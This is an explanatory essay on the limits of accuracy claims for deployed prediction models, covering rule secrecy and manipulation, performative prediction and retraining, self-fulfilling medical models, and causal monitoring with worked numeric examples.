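- *Effort*: how many people tried, how skilled they were, and how much time and money they had.
- *Access*: whether they used the public product or had more control over the model, and what they knew about its safeguards.
- *Date*: when they tried and on which version, since attackers learn and systems change.

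For example, a developer might state that in October 2026, ten experienced testers with 40 hours each and ordinary public access failed to get a specified kind of harmful help from a named version. This is much more informative than "99% safe", but it is still modest evidence. Zero successes among ten testers is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to 26% among similar people, and it provides no direct evidence about a team with six months to work. To turn the result into a rate of harm in use, the developer would also need to know how many people will try and how hard, which is largely outside its control.

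Monitoring after release helps less with deliberate attacks than with ordinary errors. If successful attacks are rare, a random sample of conversations will probably contain none, and attackers have no reason to report them. The developer needs to keep paying people to look for new attacks, and needs to correct the claim when they find one that works.

### Secrecy and disclosure

Keeping a rule secret slows adaptation. In Kenya, the standard rules performed better when participants didn't know the formula. Björkegren and colleagues also cite a study from Colombia, where local officials learned the eligibility rule for a welfare programme. The manipulation that followed amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

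But secrecy is hard to keep, as Hardt and colleagues argue, because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. Leaks may also help some people more than others. The authors in the private chat groups had an advantage over those who weren't invited, and a lender's secret formula may favour applicants who can afford an adviser. Secrecy also prevents honest applicants from learning what they could improve, and makes it harder for outsiders to check the developer's claims. Some laws limit secrecy, such as the European Union's data protection rules, which entitle people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions.

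Many companies keep their decision rules secret and retrain their models often. Björkegren and colleagues object that a company doing this discovers manipulation only by making bad decisions, which may be tolerable for an advertiser but not for a bank. In their simulations, repeated retraining sometimes took a long time to stabilize, or never did. They estimate that in their experiment, disclosing the rules would have reduced performance by less than 8% if the developer had accounted for manipulation from the start.

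For rules that decide who gets a loan or a school place, that drawback often seems worth accepting, especially if the most important inputs are hard to fake or are things that people ought to improve. A developer that keeps its rule secret should say that its accuracy figure assumes secrecy, and test how far the figure would fall if the rule became known. The case for secrecy is stronger for safeguards against misuse, because learning the details doesn't lead an attacker to improve anything worthwhile. Even then, the developer can publish how much effort its testers made, what access they had and when they did the testing, without explaining how any attack works.

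## Performative prediction: when the model changes what it predicts

If an app forecasts a jam on a bridge and enough drivers avoid the bridge as a result, the jam never forms and the forecast is wrong, even though no driver was trying to game the app. The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this problem made economic forecasting impossible. He argued in 1928 that any forecast published with enough authority would change what people did, and so change the outcome (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*). Rain forecasts don't have this problem because they don't affect whether it rains.

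Researchers use the word *performativity* for the effect of predictions on the outcomes or data they are about. The bridge forecast is *self-negating*. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives another example, in which a hospital follows up patients whom a model flags as likely to be readmitted, and the extra care keeps some of them out of hospital. A prediction can also be *self-fulfilling*, as when a website predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, and the visitor clicks on it because it is prominent.

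### Public forecasts that come true

In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani (in *The Predictability of Social Events*) and Herbert Simon (in a paper on election forecasts) responded to this kind of doubt by showing that a public forecast can come true if the forecaster allows for its effect.

Suppose a town's commuters take either a bridge or a tunnel, and an app forecasts the percentage who will take the bridge. If it forecasts 0%, then 80% take the bridge because they expect it to be empty. Each extra percentage point in the forecast moves 0.6% of commuters to the tunnel, so the percentage on the bridge is 80 − 0.6 × forecast. A forecast of 60% is therefore wrong, because only 44% then take the bridge, while a forecast of 50% is correct.

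The general argument needs only one assumption about how people respond:

1. Let F be the forecast and R(F) the outcome that follows from publishing it, both between 0 and 100.
2. If F is 0, the outcome can't be below the forecast, so R(F) − F is zero or more.
3. If F is 100, the outcome can't be above the forecast, so R(F) − F is zero or less.
4. If R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, then R(F) − F must equal zero somewhere in between. At that point the outcome equals the forecast.

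For forecasts of several quantities at once, a result from topology called Brouwer's fixed-point theorem does the work of step 4.

The argument fails without continuity. If 90% of commuters take the bridge when the forecast is below 50%, and only 10% take it when the forecast is 50% or higher, no single forecast comes true. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can still be right on average by choosing forecasts partly at random. Tossing a coin each day to choose between 49% and 51% makes the average forecast and the average outcome both 50%. His method can find such forecasts however people respond, by publishing predictions and observing the outcomes, but forecasts that are right on average can still be useless.

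A more practical objection is that the forecaster has to know R for the 1954 argument to work. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that this includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast. If half the commuters stop checking the app and behave as if the bridge were empty, a forecast of 50% leads to 65%, and the forecast that comes true is now about 62%. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in a well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. Morgenstern was wrong to rule out accurate public forecasts in general, but he was partly right about the tools, because past data alone don't reveal how people will respond to a forecast nobody has published yet.

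### A model and the data it produces

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, brought this problem into machine learning, where a model makes a separate prediction for each case. (Perdomo also led the study of Wisconsin's dropout warnings.) They write θ for a model's parameters, the numbers that fitting adjusts, and define four terms:

- The *distribution map*, D(θ), is the function from a deployed model to the data distribution that results from deploying it.
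- *Performative risk* is a model's expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces: PR(θ) = average loss of θ over cases drawn from D(θ).
- A model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower loss on the data it produces. Retraining on those data would leave it unchanged.
- A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk, with each model judged on the data that it would itself produce.

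A test before launch measures loss on data that the new model hasn't influenced, so it doesn't measure performative risk. Strategic classification, the game between a lender and its applicants, is a special case of performative prediction in which D(θ) describes people who have changed their features to get a better result.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a coin whose bias responds to the forecast. Imagine that red coins tend to land heads and blue coins tend to land tails, by the same margin. A model sees a coin's colour and announces the probability of heads. For red coins:

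forecast = 0.5 + θ

actual frequency of heads = 0.5 + μ + εθ

Here μ is the coin's own bias and ε is the strength of the response to the forecast. For blue coins the signs are reversed. Let both μ and ε be 0.2. Before anyone deploys a model, red coins land heads 70% of the time, so fitting a model to those data gives θ = 0.2. Accuracy below means the share of correct guesses when the model guesses the more likely side, and loss is again the average squared gap.

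| Model | Forecast for red coins | Actual frequency of heads | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.2, in testing | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.210 |
| θ = 0.2, deployed | 70% | 74% | 74% | 0.194 |
| θ = 0.25, stable | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| θ = 0.333, optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The stable model's forecast equals the frequency of heads it leads to, so it is perfectly calibrated, with θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. The optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.333 and is overconfident, forecasting an 83.3% chance of heads for coins that land heads 76.7% of the time.

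All of these models use the same information and guess heads for every red coin and tails for every blue one, so the whole rise in accuracy from 70% to 76.7% comes from the coins becoming more predictable. If the response runs the other way, with ε at −0.2, deploying the first model lowers its accuracy to 66%. A developer who has only the 70% test result can't tell which will happen.

### Learning and steering

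An exaggerated forecast can have the lowest loss because the squared loss has two parts, which Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, separate:

expected loss = (forecast − frequency)² + frequency × (1 − frequency)

The first part is the model's error. The second is the uncertainty in the outcome, which is greatest when the frequency is 50%. Compared with the stable model, the optimal one adds about 0.004 to the first part and subtracts about 0.009 from the second. Tsoy and colleagues find that when outcomes follow the forecast, minimising performative risk pushes forecasts and outcomes towards the extremes. When outcomes move against the forecast, the best forecast is closer to 50%, which limits how much uncertainty it adds. With ε at −0.2, the best forecast is 64.3% for coins that land heads 67.1% of the time.

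Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two ways of lowering performative risk *learning* and *steering*. Learning means predicting the existing data better. Steering means moving the data to where prediction is easier. If φ is the model now in use and θ is its possible replacement, then

PR(θ) = loss of θ on D(φ) + [loss of θ on D(θ) − loss of θ on D(φ)]

The first term measures how well θ has learned the current data, and the bracket measures the effect of steering. Suppose the stable coin model is in use and the developer considers replacing it with the optimal one. The optimal model has a higher loss on existing data, 0.194 against 0.188, but deploying it lowers its loss by 0.011, to 0.183. The developer would reject the optimal model after a test on existing data but accept it after a live trial.

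A company can therefore steer people without meaning to. If it runs live trials of several recommendation models and keeps the one that predicts clicks best, it may select the model that narrows what people watch. The company's accuracy claim would be true, but readers would probably think the model had become better at recognising people's tastes.

Steering towards lower accuracy can also be the right thing to do. When a hospital helps patients who were forecast to be readmitted, it wants those forecasts to turn out wrong. A developer reporting such a model's accuracy should state whether anyone was acting on the predictions during the measurement, since a figure from a silent trial may not hold once staff can see the scores.

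### Retraining as a way to keep a claim true

Developers often respond to distribution shift by retraining on recent data. When the model itself causes the shift, each new model shifts the data again, so retraining may never converge. In the coin example, it converges quickly. The first model, with θ = 0.2, makes red coins land heads 74% of the time, so retraining gives θ = 0.24. The new model raises the frequency to 74.8%, so the next one has θ = 0.248. The distance to the stable value of 0.25 shrinks from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002.

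Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining always settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

where ε is the *sensitivity* of the distribution map, meaning the most that the data can move for each unit of change in the model. They measure this movement by the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that cases would have to travel to turn one distribution into the other. The loss function determines the other two numbers. γ is how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β is how strongly its slope depends on the data. The proof compares what happens after deploying two different models:

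1. If the two models are a distance d apart, the data they produce are at most εd apart.
2. Moving the data by εd changes the slope of the expected loss by at most βεd.
3. Because the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, that change in slope moves its minimum by at most βεd/γ.
4. The two retrained models are therefore at most (εβ/γ) × d apart. If εβ/γ is below 1, every round of retraining brings them closer, so there is only one model they can settle on.

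If one of the two models is already stable, retraining doesn't change it, and each round multiplies the other model's distance from it by at most this factor. In the coin example, β and γ are both 2, so the factor is 0.2 and each round closes four fifths of the gap.

If commuters respond too strongly to the forecast, retraining can fail to reach a forecast that would have come true. Suppose each extra point in the bridge forecast puts off 1.5% of commuters instead of 0.6%, so that the share on the bridge is 125 − 1.5 × forecast, limited to between 0 and 100. A forecast of 50% still comes true. But an app that starts at 60% and then always forecasts the last share it observed goes to 35%, 72.5% and 16%, and ends up alternating between 100% and 0%. If the response has a jump in it, there may be no forecast that comes true. For example, if 90% of commuters take the bridge when the forecast is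 below 50% and 10% take it otherwise, retraining alternates between the two forever.

The curvature of the loss matters even when the response is weak. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a linear loss and one parameter between −1 and 1. The best value on any data is at one end of the range, and deploying it produces data for which the other end is best, so retraining moves the parameter back and forth however small ε is. They also prove that retraining can fail if the slope of the loss can change abruptly with the data or the parameters. A developer can add curvature by penalising extreme parameter values, though in the coin example this would pull the forecasts towards 50%. The theorem suits simple models such as penalised logistic regression, a standard method for credit scoring. The loss of a neural network doesn't have the required shape, so for most modern AI systems the theorem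 gives no assurance that retraining will settle.

Even when retraining works, it may not restore the developer's published claim. With ε at −0.2, the coin model's θ goes from 0.2 to 0.16 to 0.168, and its accuracy goes from 66% to 66.8% to 66.6%. The accuracy settles at 66.7%, with perfect calibration. A claim that the forecasts are calibrated would be true again, but a claim of 70% accuracy would stay false however often the developer retrained, because the coins keep moving against the forecast. The frequency stays at 70% only if the model forecasts 50% for every coin, which would make the forecasts useless.

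A stable model also looks as good as possible on the data its deployment produces, even if a different model would have done better on the data from its own deployment. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber. To find the optimal model, a developer generally has to deploy alternatives and observe the results, which is expensive for a retailer and may be unethical for a hospital.

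The developer chooses β and γ but usually doesn't know ε, so it can't check the condition before launch. But it can measure how much each retraining changes the model. In the coin example, the first change is 0.04 and the second is 0.008, a factor of one fifth. If the changes aren't getting smaller, either the response is too strong or something else is changing the data.

### Outside changes and affected samples

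In practice, the data usually also changes for reasons other than the model. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, study a mixture in which a share α of the data changes for outside reasons and the rest responds to the model. The condition for retraining to work becomes ε < γ/[(1 − α)β], which is easier to meet because data that doesn't respond to the model can't amplify the model's changes. If α varies over time, the condition uses its smallest value. However, the stable model now changes over time, so retraining has to track it.

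Suppose that half the red coins are unaffected by the forecast and land heads 70% of the time, while the other half respond as before. Retraining settles on a forecast of 72.2%. If the unaffected coins then drop to 60% and stay there, the stable forecast becomes 66.7%, and retraining reaches 67.2% in one round and 66.7% in two. But if they switch between 70% and 60% every round, each new forecast matches the previous round's frequency instead of the current one. Eventually, the forecast is 71.7% when the actual frequency is 67.2%, and 67.2% when it is 71.7%.

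Lee and Zrnic found the same contrast in simulations based on 30,000 credit records. When the outside population changed at random, retraining did better the faster that population's share shrank. When the outside population was fixed, retraining did better the larger that population's share was. Frequent retraining is therefore a reasonable way for a developer to keep a claim true when change is slow, but it offers little protection when change is erratic.

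Another problem is that the people in a pilot may respond differently from everyone else. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider a routing app that a company tests on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. In the worst case, the pilot users fulfil the predictions and the wider population negates them. If red coins in a pilot responded with ε = 0.2 and the rest with ε = −0.2, the first model would be 74% accurate in the pilot and 66% accurate after release.

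Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on how far a model's results on such a sample can differ from its results on the population. These limits get looser as the share of people who respond rises, so a pilot that changes more of its participants guarantees less about anyone else. They conclude that the first model, fitted before anyone had responded, has the tightest guarantee, and that developers should use later data to estimate how many people respond. This is compatible with the case for retraining because the two results rest on different assumptions. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the developer retrains on data from the population the model will serve, while Rodemann and colleagues assume that it keeps reusing one affected sample and knows almost nothing about how others will react. A developer that knows something about the reaction may do better than their worst case.

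The paper's guarantees are also loose. It illustrates them with German records on 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. The records contain no real predictions, so the paper treats the 1,816 people (3%) whose data changed within 14 days as having responded to a model. Even with so few responding, the guarantee allows the loss on the population to exceed the loss on the sample by up to 0.30, of which 0.29 comes from the response. Forecasting 50% for everyone has a loss of 0.69 on the same scale, so a guarantee this wide would not support a useful performance claim.

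### How large the effects are

Some of the clearest measurements come from advertising. *Performative Power* (2022) uses a study by Narayanan and Kalyanam of ads next to search results. Moving an ad from the second slot to the first raised the share of views that led to a click by roughly a fifth, from about 2.3% to 2.8%. If a search engine gives the top slot to the ad it predicts people will click, it helps cause those clicks.

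A developer can remove this effect by predicting the click rate for a given slot. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest something similar for loans, where a high predicted risk can lead to a high interest rate that makes default more likely. The lender could predict the risk of default at a stated interest rate. This works when the prediction affects the outcome through a decision that the developer records, but not when people react to the published prediction itself.

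In the housing market, people do see the prediction. The property website Zillow publishes an estimate of each home's value, called a Zestimate. *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?* (Fu, Jin and Liu, 2023) studied its effect by treating updates to Zillow's algorithm as shocks from outside the housing market. Listing and sale outcomes responded significantly to the new estimates. Soon after a home was listed or sold, Zillow's estimates for that home and comparable ones changed in turn, completing the feedback loop. In simulations, however, disturbances to the market died out after a short time, as one would expect if each cycle carries forward only part of an error.

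Even a weak response of this kind can make a model look more accurate than it is. Suppose a house would have sold for $400,000 if nobody had seen an estimate, and the published estimate is $420,000, an error of 5%. If the sale price moves a quarter of the way towards the estimate, the house sells for $405,000 and the measured error falls to 3.7%. The estimate is no better, and the buyer pays $5,000 more. *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market* notes that Zestimates tend to be less accurate in poor neighbourhoods than in rich ones, so an equal pull towards the estimate would distort prices more in poor neighbourhoods.

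There is less evidence on self-negating predictions. Wisconsin's high-risk labels had an estimated effect on graduation of about four points, similar to the shift caused by deploying the first coin model, but the true effect may have been zero. The Kenyan phone experiment found a clearer effect, with the standard rules' performance dropping by 17%. These few cases suggest that performativity can easily be large enough to make a precise claim false, but they vary too much to give a typical value that developers could assume for their own models.

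The theory's main weakness as a practical guide is that it depends on distribution maps that researchers have mostly assumed. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records how real data changed as an institution deployed one model after another. Such a dataset would cover only the models that the institution had tried, and collecting it could be very expensive or unethical. Researchers therefore usually take real records and add a formula for how people respond to the model. In their credit simulation, Perdomo and colleagues assume that applicants adjust features such as their number of credit lines according to a fixed measure of how hard those features are to change, and that doing so never changes whether they repay. Lee and Zrnic use a similar formula. These simulations fairly test whether an algorithm does what the mathematics predicts, but they provide no evidence that a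 real lender's retraining would settle. The Kenyan experiment came closer to measuring a distribution map because it estimated how hard each behaviour was to change.

The basic theory also assumes that people have finished reacting to a model before the developer retrains it. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that traffic may settle within hours of a change in route advice, while borrowers may take years to learn how a new credit model works. A lender that retrained every few months would fit each model to people still adjusting to earlier ones, and could mistake their slow reaction for an outside change in the market.

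## Good monitoring results from a harmful model, and how to detect the harm

When people act on a model's predictions, they help decide whether the predictions come true. A hospital or a lender can therefore get good monitoring results from a model that is making things worse:

1. Monitoring compares a model's predictions with the outcomes that follow.
2. Those outcomes depend partly on what people did because of the predictions.
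3. A harmful action can bring the outcomes closer to the predictions, and a helpful action can drive them apart.
4. Agreement between predictions and outcomes therefore doesn't show that the actions helped.

The second premise is false for a model whose output nobody acts on, such as one in a silent trial. The third premise is the least obvious.

### A model that becomes more accurate by doing harm

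Suppose a hospital treats everyone who has a certain illness. Patients fall into two equally common groups, and 70% of group A and 50% of group B survive. The treatment is unpleasant and scarce, so the hospital adopts a model to predict who will survive, and doctors stop treating anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 60%. Without treatment, only 20% of group B survive.

| | Everyone treated | B untreated | B untreated, model retrained |
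|---|---|---|---|
| Survival in group A | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Survival in group B | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Model's forecast for group B | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Loss (average squared gap) | 0.230 | 0.230 | 0.185 |

With only two possible scores, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who come from group A and the share of deaths that come from group B. These shares were 58% and 63% when everyone got treatment, and they rise to 78% and 73%. In group B, 30 more patients out of every 100 die, yet the higher AUC makes the model seem much better at telling patients apart.

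The loss doesn't reveal the problem either, because a 50% forecast has a loss of 0.25 whether or not the patient survives. The model is poorly calibrated at first, since it forecasts 50% survival for group B and only 20% survive, but developers usually respond to that by retraining. The retrained model forecasts 20%, which is now correct, and doctors have even less reason to treat group B.

The hospital treated the patients most likely to survive, when it should have treated those whom treatment helps most. If 65% of group A would survive without treatment, treating 100 of them saves five lives, while treating 100 from group B saves thirty.

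Van Amsterdam and his co-authors describe a medically realistic version. A cancer centre wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying patients, so it uses a model to predict survival and treats only those predicted to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond better to it.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) calls a model self-fulfilling if its AUC is at least as high after deployment as before. It calls a model harmful to a group if deploying it makes that group's outcomes worse than under the old treatment policy. A model that meets both conditions is a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy.

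The main result covers a simple setting. The model uses one yes-or-no fact about each patient, doctors used to treat either everyone or no one, and they now treat only patients whose forecast is above a threshold. The mix of patients stays the same. In this setting, a substantial range of models are harmful self-fulfilling prophecies. If treatment helps every patient and doctors withdraw it from those with the worst outlook, the model always does harm and its AUC never falls. A model with a high AUC on old data can still be harmful. In simulations with ordinary treatment effects, the AUC of harmful models sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

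Since only one group's treatment changes in this setting, a hospital can work out from the old policy and the change in AUC whether the model did harm:

| Old policy | Whom doctors now treat | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Patients likely to do well | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat no one | Patients likely to do well | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everyone | Patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
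| Treat no one | Patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

Van Amsterdam and his co-authors recommend this table only for examining a model that a hospital has already deployed without a proper trial. Hospitals rarely treated all patients or none before deploying a model, and the AUC can change for reasons unrelated to the model.

In the example, the hospital could also notice that overall survival had fallen from 60% to 45%. Tracking outcomes is worthwhile, but simply comparing them before and after deployment can mislead, because hospitals change other treatments and admit different patients over the same period.

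### Models that stay calibrated

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if the same model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has not improved any treatment decision. If 50% of group B survived before and 50% survive now, then either group B's treatment hasn't changed or the change made no difference to survival. The proof applies to a model that nobody has retrained, so it doesn't cover the retrained model in the example, which is calibrated after deployment but would have been badly wrong about group B when everyone got treatment.

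They call such a model useless for treatment decisions, which is a little too strong. If the treatment had never helped group B survive, withdrawing it would spare patients the side effects while leaving survival at 50% and the model calibrated. Forecasts can also help families prepare or a hospital plan its beds without changing anyone's survival. And where many kinds of patient share one score, a gain for some could hide a loss for others. Still, the result shows that a developer shouldn't offer lasting calibration as evidence that a model saves lives, because saving lives would have made the model's own forecasts wrong.

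### Warnings that prevent what they predict

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone. If the treatment works, the patient's blood pressure never drops that low and the warning looks like a false alarm.

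Suppose such a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. If nobody acts, 60 of them have the predicted event, as do 45 of the 900 unflagged patients. If doctors treat everyone the model flags, only 10 of the 100 have it.

| | Nobody acts | Doctors act |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the event | 105 | 55 |
| Warnings that come true | 60% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 57% | 18% |
| AUC | 0.76 | 0.54 |

The warnings prevent 50 events, yet the model's AUC is barely above chance. A hospital might therefore drop the model, or retrain it on the new data, in which the kind of patient the old model flagged has a 10% risk. If the hospital issues warnings only when the predicted risk is above 30%, these patients would no longer trigger them, and 60 out of 100 would have the event, as before the warnings. The next retraining would bring the warnings back, and the one after that would remove them again.

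Retraining can also produce an accurate score that leads to worse care. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment, and whose doctors treat more intensively when the score is higher. The score could settle at 30%, leading to milder treatment that leaves the risk at 30%. The model would then be correct and performatively stable, meaning that retraining would not change the score, but the patient would have been better off with a score of 50% because the doctors would have treated them more intensively.

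When a model's predictions cause patients to lose a treatment instead of gaining one, retraining makes the harm permanent. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that puts oxygen into the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO, and they die. After retraining, the model predicts 0%. Even if ECMO improves enough to save these patients, the hospital can't discover this because it doesn't give them the treatment.

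*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, which would slow the feedback loop. But if the hospital discounts every patient whose outcome was influenced this way, it has only old data about such patients. If it keeps the ones whom doctors treated against the model's advice, it is relying on a small, unusual group.

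A poor result after deployment doesn't show that a warning works. Wisconsin's dropout scores understated students' chances of graduating. A successful warning system's scores would do the same, but the gap was far larger than the labels could plausibly have caused. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend recording how often clinicians follow a model's advice. If doctors acted on only 5% of the warnings, treatment can't explain why most of the warnings didn't come true.

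### Why a model's own data cannot refute it

Perdomo proves that a predictor can pass every calibration test in a very broad class on the data it produces and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. His example has no information about individuals, only a forecast p of the chance that an event will happen. The event's actual chance is one percentage point higher than p if p is 50% or less, and one point lower otherwise.

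As in the bridge example with a jump, no single forecast comes true, but the forecaster can be right on average by tossing a coin to choose between 50% and a number very slightly above it. The event then happens 51% of the time after one forecast and 49% of the time after the other. The tests in the theorem can use any weights that change smoothly with the forecast, but such weights can't separate two almost identical forecasts, so the errors cancel out. A test that did separate them would find an error of only one point.

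The forecaster is therefore almost perfectly calibrated, but its loss is 0.25, the same as for someone who knows nothing and always says 50%. This is the worst loss any forecast in the example can have. Always forecasting 0% would have a loss of only 0.01, because the event would then happen 1% of the time.

But in the data from the first forecaster's deployment, the event happens half the time, so a forecast of 0% would have a loss of 0.50, twice that of the forecaster already in use. More data wouldn't help, because the outcomes that would favour the alternative occur only if someone deploys it. Any performatively stable model presents this problem, because no alternative has a lower loss on the data from that model's own deployment. Likewise, once doctors at the hospital stop treating group B, its new records contain no treated patients from that group, so they can't show that treatment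 works.

Perdomo's example is artificial because it assumes that outcomes follow the forecast almost exactly. It shows that well-calibrated forecasts can be useless, but not how often this happens. It also shows a problem with using accuracy as the goal. If the event is graduating from school, forecasting 0% for everyone and forecasting 100% for everyone both have a loss of 0.01, but 1% of pupils graduate under the first forecast and 99% under the second.

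### Three things a claim could mean

A developer who says that a medical model "works" could mean any of three things. The table shows what each would mean for the treatment model and the warning described above.

| Quantity | Treatment model | Warning model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under current practice | AUC 0.75 | AUC 0.54 |
| Accuracy had nobody acted on the model | AUC 0.60 | AUC 0.76 |
| Benefit compared with no model | 15 fewer survivors per 100 patients | 5 fewer events per 100 patients |

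Ordinary monitoring measures accuracy under current practice, which is the right measure for planning, such as estimating how many beds a hospital will need next week. Warnings should be judged by how accurate they would have been if nobody had acted on them, because a doctor who sees a risk score wants to know what will happen without extra treatment. Patients would still get their usual care, so the accuracy claim should state what that care was. Patients care about benefit, and both kinds of accuracy are poor guides to it. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, American and European guidance on monitoring medical AI concentrates on predictive performance.

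A developer can calculate accuracy under current practice from ordinary records. The other two quantities concern things that didn't happen, so estimating them requires either assumptions about how people chose their actions or a group in which actions were assigned at random.

### Correcting for treatment with existing records

One simple idea is to judge a warning only on patients whom doctors didn't treat, but those patients are mostly the ones with low scores. *Inverse probability weighting* corrects for this by counting each untreated patient more heavily if patients like them usually got treatment:

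weight of an untreated patient = 1 / chance that a similar patient goes untreated

Suppose a model flags 1,000 of 2,000 patients as likely to return to hospital. Doctors arrange follow-up visits for 80% of the flagged patients and 10% of the others. Of the 200 flagged patients without follow-up, 100 return, and of the 900 unflagged patients without follow-up, 90 return. The model therefore flagged 100 of the 190 patients who returned without follow-up, a sensitivity of 53%. To correct for the follow-up visits, each of these patients is weighted by the inverse of the share of their group that had no follow-up, which is 1/0.2 = 5 for flagged patients and 1/0.9 = 1.11 for unflagged patients. The 100 flagged patients then represent 500, and the 90 unflagged patients represent 100. The corrected sensitivity is 500/600, or 83%.

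The method depends on two assumptions. *Exchangeability* means that the records contain everything that affected both the doctor's choice and the outcome. If doctors arranged visits for patients who looked frail and nobody wrote that down, the untreated patients were healthier than their records suggest. *Positivity* means that every kind of patient has some chance of going untreated. If doctors followed up 99% of 1,000 flagged patients, the ten untreated patients would represent all 1,000, and one more return to hospital among them would add 100 to the estimate. This problem gets worse as doctors trust the model more and leave fewer flagged patients untreated. Analysts can use the records to check positivity but not exchangeability.

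The main burden on the hospital is keeping good records of who got which treatment and why. Patients don't lose any care, but the ethical objection is that they bear the risk if an assumption fails and a harmful model stays in use. A hospital can reduce that risk by checking the corrected figure against a small randomised group. If it can't, it should publish the assumption along with the figure.

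Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, use the known effect of the treatment instead. For the warning model, their correction amounts to

corrected share of warnings that are right = observed share + (events prevented / warnings)

If earlier research shows that the treatment prevents 50 events among 100 such patients, the corrected share is 10% + 50/100 = 60%, as it was before anyone acted. This correction shows how large a change is, as well as that it occurred. But the result depends heavily on the assumed treatment effect. If the treatment actually prevents only 30 events, the correct share is 40%. The method also assumes that the model influences doctors only through its warnings, and it doesn't yet cover models that score a patient repeatedly, as most sepsis models do.

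### Causal monitoring designs

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, combine these corrections with continuous testing. Their example is again a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital, this time within 30 days, and a doctor who can arrange a follow-up visit. They compare three claims that a hospital could monitor, each with two sources of data, one where doctors decide who gets a visit and one where the hospital assigns visits at random, with probabilities it sets.

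| Claim to monitor | Needs, if doctors decide | Needs, if chance decides | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough of the predictions are correct on average | Exchangeability, positivity and a preliminary study of how doctors choose | Known chances above zero | Can miss a failure in one group |
| Enough are correct in each named group | The same | The same | Takes more data to set the limits |
| No group's forecasts are overconfident | Exchangeability | No extra assumption | An alarm is harder to interpret |

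Each design adds up the shortfalls from the promised level and raises an alarm when the total since any earlier date gets too large. The designs for the first two claims use inverse weights. The third design needs no weights because it compares each forecast with the outcome under the action the patient actually received.

In simulations, Feng and colleagues made patients' risk jump after the 500th patient and limited the chance of a false alarm to 10% over 4,000 patients. Monitoring without any correction was the fastest method when the jump affected everyone, partly because follow-up visits had already made the model look worse, but it was among the slowest in some other cases. Of the corrected designs, the check for overconfidence was consistently the most likely to detect a failure. However, an alarm from this check doesn't show that a published accuracy claim is now false, because it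 may come from a very small group or from a model that was never well calibrated.

Letting chance decide who got a visit sped up detection when the risk changed for patients with a visit, because more patients got one, but slowed it when the risk changed for patients without a visit. The ethical objection is that some high-risk patients miss a visit by chance. In response, the hospital can make the recommended action more likely without making it certain, as in the simulations. If 90% of high-risk patients get a visit, the remaining 10% still provide evidence, though each of them counts ten times.

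*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows that a hospital can sometimes monitor untreated patients without any weights. It has to compare patients with the same predicted risk, and any difference in true risk between the treated and the untreated has to stay constant. Suppose untreated patients with a 30% score always have a true risk five points below that of everyone with that score. If the overall risk at that score rises by ten points, the risk among the untreated will also rise by ten points. But the method detects changes more slowly as doctors come to trust the model and leave fewer high-risk patients untreated, and it fails if that trust changes which patients they leave untreated.

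### Holdout groups

A *holdout group* is a set of cases, ideally chosen at random, in which nobody acts on the model's output. With a medical model, doctors give these patients the usual care without seeing their scores, but the developer can still record them. The developer can then compare the scores with the patients' outcomes to measure the model's accuracy when nobody acts on it, and compare the group's outcomes with other patients' to measure the benefit of using the model. Patients who got a score but no treatment can't substitute for a holdout group, because doctors had reasons for not treating them.

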